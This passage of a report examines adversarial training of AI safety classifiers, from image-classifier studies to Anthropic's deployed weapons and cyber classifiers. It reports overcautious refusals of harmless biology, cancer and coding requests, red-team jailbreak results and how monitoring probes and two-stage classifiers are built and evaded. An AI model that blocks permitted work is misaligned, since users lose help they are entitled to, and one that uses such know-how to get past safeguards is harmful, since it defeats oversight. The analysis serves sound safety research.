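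Xue and colleagues replace the fixed weight with a rule that depends on the angle between the ordinary and adversarial gradients. The developer chooses a target for the cosine of this angle, such as 0.8. If the cosine is above the target, training uses the ordinary gradient alone. If it is below, training adds enough of the ordinary gradient to the adversarial one to reach the target. In the example, it would add 1.6 times g₁, which gives (0.8, 0.6). A step against this gradient lowers the ordinary loss 80% as fast as a step against g₁ would, but slightly raises the adversarial loss, so the rule favors ordinary accuracy when the gradients conflict severely.

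On CIFAR-10, the rule gave an ordinary accuracy of 86.6%, compared with 82.4% for the usual weighted average. Accuracy under a standard attack was 74.4%, compared with 47.0%, but this gain is doubtful. When the researchers let the attack make changes four times as large, accuracy fell only to 70.3%. Networks normally fail almost completely against changes that large, so the attack probably missed changes that would have fooled the network. If the network is less robust than it appears, it may have gained ordinary accuracy by giving up robustness.

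A team can also reduce the conflict by changing the labels. In *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training*, Levi and Kontorovich (2024) doubled the number of classes, labeling an attacked picture of a cat "attacked cat" instead of "cat". The network can then learn two simple boundaries instead of one complicated boundary around both kinds of picture. When it classifies a new picture, either label counts as "cat". The network reached 95.01% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, about what networks achieve without any hardening. Levi and Kontorovich say they were not trying to match the most robust methods.

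A safety classifier trained this way would have four labels: harmful, disguised harmful, safe and disguised safe. It would need examples of disguised safe messages, which the 2019 attack data didn't contain. Trained on similar data, it would learn to treat disguised messages as harmful.

Xhonneux and colleagues tested two ways to protect a chat model's ordinary behaviour while hardening it. The first trained the model on seven ordinary examples for each harmful one. The second used no ordinary examples, but its loss penalised the model for moving away from its original answers. Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, answered 39 of 40 harmless requests before hardening, 26 after the first method and 36 after the second. The methods also differed in other ways, including the number of passes over the data, and a second model answered all 40 requests after either method. The result still gives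 some support for keeping a hardened classifier close to the original.

Xhonneux and colleagues also found a direct case of over-optimisation. In early trials, the part of the loss that pushes the model away from harmful answers tended to dominate training, and the most affected models stopped answering harmless requests. The team therefore set limits on the adversarial parts of the loss, beyond which further progress hardly counted. A developer of safety classifiers could do the same by ignoring an attack once the classifier recognises it with, say, 95% confidence.

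### Continuing from the last version or retraining on everything

In each round, Qi and colleagues and Howe and colleagues kept training the previous round's model. The 2019 team and Sangfor instead trained a new model on the data from every round. None of them tried both methods on the same data, so it is unknown which better preserves accuracy on ordinary data.

Continuing to train the existing model takes much less compute than training a fresh one each round. Suppose a classifier has 100,000 original examples and goes through ten rounds that each add 4,000 attacks. With a single pass over the data in each round, training a fresh model every time processes 1.22 million examples in total. Continuing on each round's new attacks and an equal number of old examples processes 80,000.

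As training continues, the model may forget what it is no longer trained on. Wang and Ding (2025) looked for this in image classifiers in *Exploring the Forgetting in Adversarial Training*. They divided training into five stages and, in each stage, saved the attacked images that the network classified correctly. They then tested the finished network on all five sets. A network that had forgotten nothing would score 100% on each set.

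| Dataset | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.4% | 91.4% | 89.2% | 90.7% | 90.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.7% | 87.9% | 88.3% | 89.3% | 89.4% |
| House numbers | 88.6% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.9% | 90.2% |
| TinyImageNet | 59.0% | 81.5% | 80.7% | 81.1% | 75.8% |

Wang and Ding interpret the losses as forgetting, but the scores mostly lack the steady rise from the first stage to the last that gradual forgetting of old attacks should produce. On CIFAR-10, the finished network misclassified about 10% of the images even from the final stage. Many of the lost images were probably close to the decision boundary, where small changes in the network flip the classification back and forth. Only the first-stage images on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet stand out clearly, and those were attacks on a network that had barely begun to learn.

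Wang and Ding's remedy is to train the network to match the predictions of several of its earlier versions, weighting each version more heavily on the images it classified confidently and correctly. They report that this raises accuracy on attacked images and keeps accuracy on ordinary images high.

Howe and colleagues reduce the risk by sampling each round's attacks from all the attacks so far. The sampling favours recent attacks and those the classifier handles poorly, and an example ranked 140 places lower is half as likely to be chosen. This is a compromise between the two methods, but they didn't test it against either.

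A hardened classifier might lose its robustness if developers later retrain it on ordinary data. Omar and Mohaisen (2022) set out to study this with hate-speech classifiers in *Making Adversarially-Trained Language Models Forget with Model Retraining*. Their attacks on a dataset of ironic tweets reduced the accuracy of a version of BERT to 12.7%, and training on the attacks raised it to 78.4%. When they attacked the hardened model on two other datasets, its accuracy was 21.7% on hateful tweets and 16.7% on offensive ones, each only about 8 points higher than before hardening.

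These figures show that robustness learned on one kind of tweet barely carried over to others. They don't show forgetting, because the published results include no test on the ironic tweets after later training on ordinary data. Omar and Mohaisen also didn't report how the hardened models performed on unattacked tweets.

### Which version to keep and when to stop

Neural networks usually do no worse on new data when they train for longer, so developers often let training run to the end. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) showed that doing this in adversarial training makes networks worse at classifying new attacked images. On CIFAR-10, the error rate on attacked test images fell to 43.2% partway through training and then climbed to 51.4% by the end. On ImageNet, it rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. The networks kept improving on the attacked images they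 trained on, so developers could not have detected the problem from the training error alone. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting.

The researchers tried several standard remedies, such as penalising large parameters and blanking out parts of the training images, but none worked better by itself than stopping training early. To choose the stopping point, they held back 1,000 training images and kept the version of the model that did best on them under attack. That version had an error of 46.9% on attacked test images, compared with 46.7% for the best version they could have picked.

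Early stopping also affects comparisons between recipes. TRADES, a method that balances robustness against accuracy, had a published error of 43.4% under attack. Rice and colleagues reached 42.3% with the same kind of network and plain adversarial training by stopping at the right time. A new recipe's advantage can therefore come from a better stopping point, unless researchers choose that point the same way for both recipes.

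Robust overfitting differs from what happened in 2019. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) notes that accuracy on ordinary images keeps improving while accuracy on attacked ones falls. In this setting, a team that stops training at the most robust version therefore gives up a little ordinary accuracy. The cause also differs, because the network makes many passes over the same images, whereas each round of attacks on a safety classifier brings new examples. Teams that fine-tune language models often make only a few passes and may stop before robust overfitting appears.

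More data also helps with this. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* reports that the overfitting disappeared when training included 500,000 extra images labelled by another model. Rice and colleagues found that with similar data, the error swung widely late in training. The average error of 47.1% was no better than early stopping had achieved, but the best version of the model reached 40.2%.

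To choose which version of a safety classifier to release, a team needs two held-out sets, one of attacks and one of ordinary messages. If it tests only on attacks, it might release a version that flags too much harmless text. Sangfor's release rule has this weakness because it requires tests on new and earlier threats but not on a general benchmark.

A thousand examples were enough for Rice and colleagues because their networks misclassified almost half of the attacked images. A classifier with a false positive rate of 0.1% would raise only about one false alarm on 1,000 safe messages. By the formula behind Kaur's figures, a team needs about 23,500 safe messages for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%. Checking them takes less work than that number suggests, because when harm is rare, nearly all traffic is safe and people need to check only the messages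 that the classifier flags.

### Resetting the threshold

After a round of adversarial training, a team can keep the old threshold or choose a new one using either attacks, as the 2019 team did, or ordinary messages. No experiment described here compares these options with everything else held fixed. Ilin and colleagues' results suggest that the choice matters, since their classifier's F1 on real chatbot messages fell even though it ranked them better than before.

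Whichever option it chooses, a team should compare versions at the same false positive rate. Suppose it wants to know whether a third round of attacks did any harm. It has 20,000 safe messages and 1,000 harmful ones, all ordinary, which it uses in every round and never trains on. It also has 500 new attacks, half of them written against each version, because attacks chosen for beating only one version would favour the other. The operator accepts a false positive rate of 0.5%, which is 100 of the 20,000 safe messages. The comparison then takes three steps:

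1. Run both versions on every message and save the scores.
2. For each version, sort the safe messages by score and set the threshold at the score of the 100th highest.
3. Count how many ordinary harmful messages and how many attacks score at or above that threshold.

The table gives invented results.

| Version | Threshold | Safe messages flagged | Ordinary harmful messages caught | Attacks caught |
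|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2 | 0.50 | 100 | 900 | 200 |
| Round 3, old threshold | 0.50 | 240 | 925 | 325 |
| Round 3, new threshold | 0.71 | 100 | 870 | 290 |

At the same false positive rate, round 3 raised the classifier's recall by 18 points on attacks but lowered it by 3 points on ordinary harmful messages, so the classifier became slightly worse at separating ordinary harmful messages from safe ones. This decline doesn't show at the old threshold, where round 3 seems to have improved the classifier on both kinds of harmful message.

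Because both versions judged the same messages, the team can check whether the difference is due to chance by looking at the messages on which they disagree. For example, the round 2 version could have caught 50 ordinary harmful messages that the round 3 version missed, and missed 20 that the round 3 version caught. The difference of 30 would have a standard error of about √(50 + 20), or 8.4, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. The threshold is based on just 100 flagged safe messages, so the team should also repeat the comparison with thresholds that flag 80 and 120.

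Whether to release the new version depends on what share of harmful messages are attacks. If that share is s, round 3 gains 18s points of overall recall and loses 3(1 − s) points. These are equal when s is one seventh, so the new version catches more harm overall only if more than about 14% of harmful messages are attacks like those in the test.

Some guard models answer in words and give no score. For these, the team can instead use the probability that the model assigns to the word "unsafe" before it answers.

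### Model size

In theory, larger classifiers should lose less accuracy on ordinary data from adversarial training. Howe and colleagues tested this with ten Pythia models with between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters.

Before adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, an attack that almost always fooled the smallest model fooled the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Adversarial training made models of every size more robust. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust, but they used more computing power overall because each round required more.

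Small models didn't show the expected loss of accuracy on ordinary data. Howe and colleagues gave the smallest models up to 60 rounds of adversarial training and the largest only 5, yet under the main attack every model kept or improved its accuracy on unattacked data. As with the heavy weight on attacks, the likely reason is that even a small model can learn to ignore a string of nonsense. Attacks written by people might still exceed a small classifier's capacity.

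Another test supports this reading. When the program inserted the nonsense near the end of the text instead of at the end, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept less. When it put the nonsense at the beginning, no model was reliably robust. The models had partly learned where to expect the nonsense, which has little effect on their performance on ordinary text.

Findings about model size can also depend on how the models are trained. An earlier version of the work, *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* by Howe, Zajac and colleagues, trained models on random strings and then attacked them with optimised ones. Only models with more than 100 million parameters resisted well. In the newer version, which used more ordinary training data and a different schedule, small models benefited more from the random strings than large ones did.

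Rice and colleagues also varied the size of their image classifiers. Wider networks were more robust, but all of them got worse if training went on too long, so choosing the right checkpoint matters for larger models too.

A team with a fixed amount of compute may do better with a smaller model and more rounds. In FAR AI's earlier experiments, a model with 17.6 million parameters trained for eight rounds was more robust than one with 44.7 million trained for four, and its training took slightly less compute. But the smaller model may be less accurate from the start. On film reviews, accuracy before any attack was as low as 86.1% for the smallest Pythia model, while the largest never scored below 95.5%.

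## Evidence from deployed classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed record of how hardened safety classifiers perform on real traffic. Between early 2025 and early 2026, its classifiers for weapons-related requests became harder to get past and refused fewer users. Anthropic redesigned the whole system over that time, so the record doesn't show what adversarial training did by itself. In June 2026, Anthropic retrained a classifier to block one newly reported attack, and the classifier then flagged more ordinary programming requests, which looks more like the 2019 result.

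### A prototype that refused 44% of traffic

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They started from a constitution, a list of rules about what is harmful (such as obtaining restricted chemicals) and what is harmless (such as explaining high-school chemistry). A language model wrote harmful and harmless requests and replies. Programs then translated, paraphrased and disguised these examples, and a language model wrote further attacks based on descriptions of known jailbreaks.

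Sharma and colleagues recommend checking that an attack draws a harmful answer from a model without safety training. This check doesn't depend on whether the classifier catches the attack, so their data should be less distorted than the 2019 attacks, all of which the classifier had missed. They also warn that low-quality attacks may make a classifier worse, though they didn't test all of their advice in controlled experiments.

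They built the first version to be as robust as possible. Paid attackers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it, and none found a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions. But this version also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, far too much for a real product.

To make the system usable, Sharma and colleagues greatly expanded the harmless rules, reset the thresholds and added more kinds of disguise to the training data. With the prototype's weapons rules, the revised method refused about 1.74% of traffic. It also let through fewer attacks in a sample written against the prototype. A higher threshold alone would have let through more, so the revised classifiers must have been better at telling those attacks from ordinary traffic. However, the comparison favours the revised version because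 nobody had yet tried to beat it.

For a third version, which covered only chemical weapons, they chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping false positives under fixed limits. For example, the classifiers were allowed to raise the refusal rate on longer WildChat conversations by at most 0.5 percentage points. Because false positives were capped, any damage from training would appear mainly as misses, as with Redwood's injury filter.

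This version blocked 95% of attacks, compared with 14% for Claude without classifiers. On 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. Because that number is so small, the true increase could be from about 0.2 to 0.6 points. The increase was larger on questions about chemistry.

In one experiment, Sharma and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of attack data by training classifiers with different numbers of disguises and comparing them at the same false positive rate. Classifiers trained with more disguises generally caught more attacks, so the extra data did more than move the threshold. But the harmful examples in that test were attacks, so the result doesn't show whether the classifiers got better or worse at catching plainly worded harmful requests.

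### Four systems compared

A year later, Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They again paid people to attack each one, and counted a serious failure whenever a single attack method got detailed answers to most of the test questions.

| System | Live requests refused | Serious failures | Attack queries | Failures per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 |
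| One classifier that reads both | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Two stages, with a newer base model | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Final system | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 |

The final system ran in shadow mode on live traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, recording its verdicts without acting on them. From the first design to the last, the refusal rate fell by about a third and the rate of serious failures fell by almost three quarters.

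The fall in failures is uncertain because the final rate is based on a single failure. If the first and last systems were equally robust, chance would still produce a split at least this favourable to the last one about 15% of the time. Pooling the three newer systems gives firmer evidence, since attackers found 8 failures in 993,000 queries and chance would produce a result that good only about 4% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the attackers' task before testing the last two systems, replacing half of the test questions, raising the rewards and giving attackers more information.

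Cunningham and colleagues overstate the improvement by comparing the final 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. The older figure is a share of conversations and the newer one is a share of requests, and one conversation can contain many requests. Their rebuilt version of the 2025 design refused 0.073% of live requests, which is a fairer baseline.

The last step in the table also looks like an ordinary trade-off. Serious failures were rarer in the final system than in the two-stage system, but refusals were about two fifths more common. Cunningham and colleagues may have accepted the extra refusals because the final system was much cheaper to run.

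All four systems used thresholds set with public data. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of the first two systems so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, but one refused almost twice as much live traffic as the other. Classifiers with the same refusal rate on a public dataset can therefore have quite different rates in use.

### How refusals and failures could fall together

The largest drop in refusals came from replacing the separate classifiers with one that reads each reply alongside its request. Cunningham and colleagues gave their usual request classifier the reply as well, with no special training. The request exposes replies written in code words, and it should also help clear technical replies to harmless questions. With this extra information, the classifier can miss fewer harmful replies and also block fewer harmless ones.

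Cunningham and colleagues also used a better base model for the two-stage system's main classifier, training it from Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Haiku 3.5. Sharma and colleagues had found that larger classifiers caught more attacks at the same false positive rate, and a newer model probably helps in a similar way.

Adding a first stage that uses little compute let the system flag many requests without refusing more people. In the final system, the first stage checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a classifier that uses more compute. Fewer than 1 in 100 of those requests end in a refusal. If the first stage had refused everything it flagged, the refusal rate would have been about 110 times as high. OpenAI also uses two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues, but its first stage checks for sensitive topics such as biology, while Anthropic's checks for attacks. In both designs,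 the second stage can't catch anything that the first one lets through.

The final system also combines two kinds of classifier. The first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers inside Claude as it writes. The second is a separate language model that reads the text. Each gives a log-odds score, and the system combines them:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

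Suppose the system refuses when the final score is above zero. A harmless chemistry question might score +1 on the probe and −3 on the classifier, for a final score of −0.8, so the system answers. An attack might score +3 and −0.5, for a final score of about +1.4, so the system refuses. In both cases, combining the scores corrects a mistake that one of them alone would have caused. This works only if the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores on attacks agreed less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, so it would have been a poor choice to make the final decision alone.

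A classifier that checks a reply while Claude is writing it can raise a false alarm at every token. Cunningham and colleagues therefore trained the probe with its scores averaged over 16 tokens and with a loss that heavily penalises confident flags in harmless text. With the refusal rate on WildChat held at 0.1%, each change reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both reduced it further.

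These results show that a hardened classifier can be robust and fairly unobtrusive while using little compute. They can't show whether adversarial training made it better or worse on ordinary requests, because Cunningham and colleagues didn't train a version of the final system without attacks. Comparing the systems doesn't isolate the effect either, because the base model, the classifier design and the version of Claude they protected also changed.

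### What a refusal rate leaves out

The 0.05% refusal rate doesn't measure recall, and nobody has published labels for a random sample of the 99.95% of requests that the final system allowed. The attackers' results don't measure recall on ordinary requests either, because attackers avoid the plain wording that most people use. If adversarial training had made the classifier worse at recognising plainly worded harmful requests, the refusal rate would have fallen, which would have looked like an improvement.

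The refusal rate also doesn't show how many refusals were mistakes. If 0.01% of requests were harmful, at least four in five of the final system's refusals were wrong. If 0.05% were harmful, every refusal might have been right. Reviewing a few hundred refused requests would settle this, but the paper doesn't report such a review.

The average refusal rate, like the overall false positive rate of Shire and Kim's detector, does not show which users are affected. If chemistry questions made up 1% of traffic and accounted for every refusal, the system would refuse 5% of them.

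### Who met the safeguards on Fable 5

Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June 2026, is an example of how unevenly refusals can be distributed. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that flagged requests go to the older, less capable Opus 4.8 in under 5% of sessions. That figure includes correct blocks, so it isn't a false positive rate (The Hacker News, 2026).

This figure also can't be compared directly with the 0.05% above, because a session can contain many requests and Fable 5's safeguards cover much more than Sonnet 4.5's. The 0.05% came from a system guarding Sonnet 4.5, whose filters target what Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* describes as a narrow category of weapons-related content. For Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately sent most questions about biology and chemistry to the weaker model.

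The effect was uneven across tests. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* compares Fable 5's scores with and without Opus 4.8's help on the requests that Fable 5 refused. Counting those refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score on a broad index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. A company that tracked only the overall average would have missed that drop of nearly 38 points.

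A user called seconds0 found the same pattern in a small test of 120 multiple-choice exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. Fable 5 blocked 43 of them (36%), including all 15 on high-school biology and 11 of the 15 on virology. It blocked none of the 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, and Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The gap between high-school biology and mathematics is too large to be chance, though the smaller gap between high-school biology and virology could be.

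Users' complaints also mostly concerned biology and cybersecurity. Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) found that Claude switched to the weaker model for basic questions about cancer. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that the same happened with his routine incident response work. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* lists bug reports about harmless messages and about help with a security architect's résumé. These complaints can't give an error rate because nobody knows how many similar requests went through. Some users may not have written the text that caused the problem, because the classifiers also check files, search results and saved memory, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*.

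A blocked question about cancer was a false positive in the sense that the question was harmless. But Anthropic had decided to block nearly all biology at launch, so the classifier may have applied its rules correctly. In that case, the rules caused the block, rather than a problem in training.

According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the classifier's rules in August to describe harmless uses in detail, produced new training data from them and retrained the classifier. Biology requests then went to the weaker model about 85% less often. Anthropic checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful and risky research questions, but published no recall figures. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so the change helped patients and students much more than professional biologists.

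### Retraining against one reported attack

In the June case, Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In about two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked this method in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Broad rules can't explain these false positives, because Anthropic lists debugging and secure coding among the harmless uses that its cyber classifiers are not meant to block. Training against the attack therefore seems to have made the classifier worse by Anthropic's own standard, at least at the threshold it chose. Anthropic didn't say how much false positives increased or compare the two versions at the same false positive rate, so a more cautious threshold could explain the whole increase. The new classifier may also have learned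 to associate harmless code with the attack, since both involve finding mistakes in software.

Anthropic expected another change that month to increase false positives too. It had at first hidden the safeguards that limit Fable 5's help with developing advanced AI models, then apologised and made them visible. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and cause very few false positives. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes the company's warning that users would see more false positives until the classifiers improved. Anthropic also told Fortune (2026) that false positives might rise as it refined the classifiers "to respond to new threats." These are expectations rather than measurements, but they match what happened to the cyber classifier.

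Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, describes cyber classifiers that blocked far less defensive coding than Fable 5's, though still more than those of Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Anthropic had repeatedly extended the new classifiers' training data with attacks written by automated attackers. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports that Anthropic put the reduction in false positives at 60%.

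To measure the change on defensive coding, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from two earlier models, had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions, and counted how many of those each classifier would block. This is more useful than counting all refusals because it measures false positives among the people most likely to get them. But Anthropic had also loosened its rules, and Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from better training.

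A classifier with a low block rate may also be missing harmful requests. Sonnet 5 blocked less defensive coding than Fable 5.1, but its safeguards also missed some attempts to find vulnerabilities in compiled programs, which Anthropic wants to stop. Fable 5.1's classifiers did so well on Anthropic's test of harmful cyber requests that the test could no longer show improvement. The test would also be poor at detecting a small loss of recall on ordinary harmful requests, because a classifier can get slightly worse and still catch every example in a test that is too easy.
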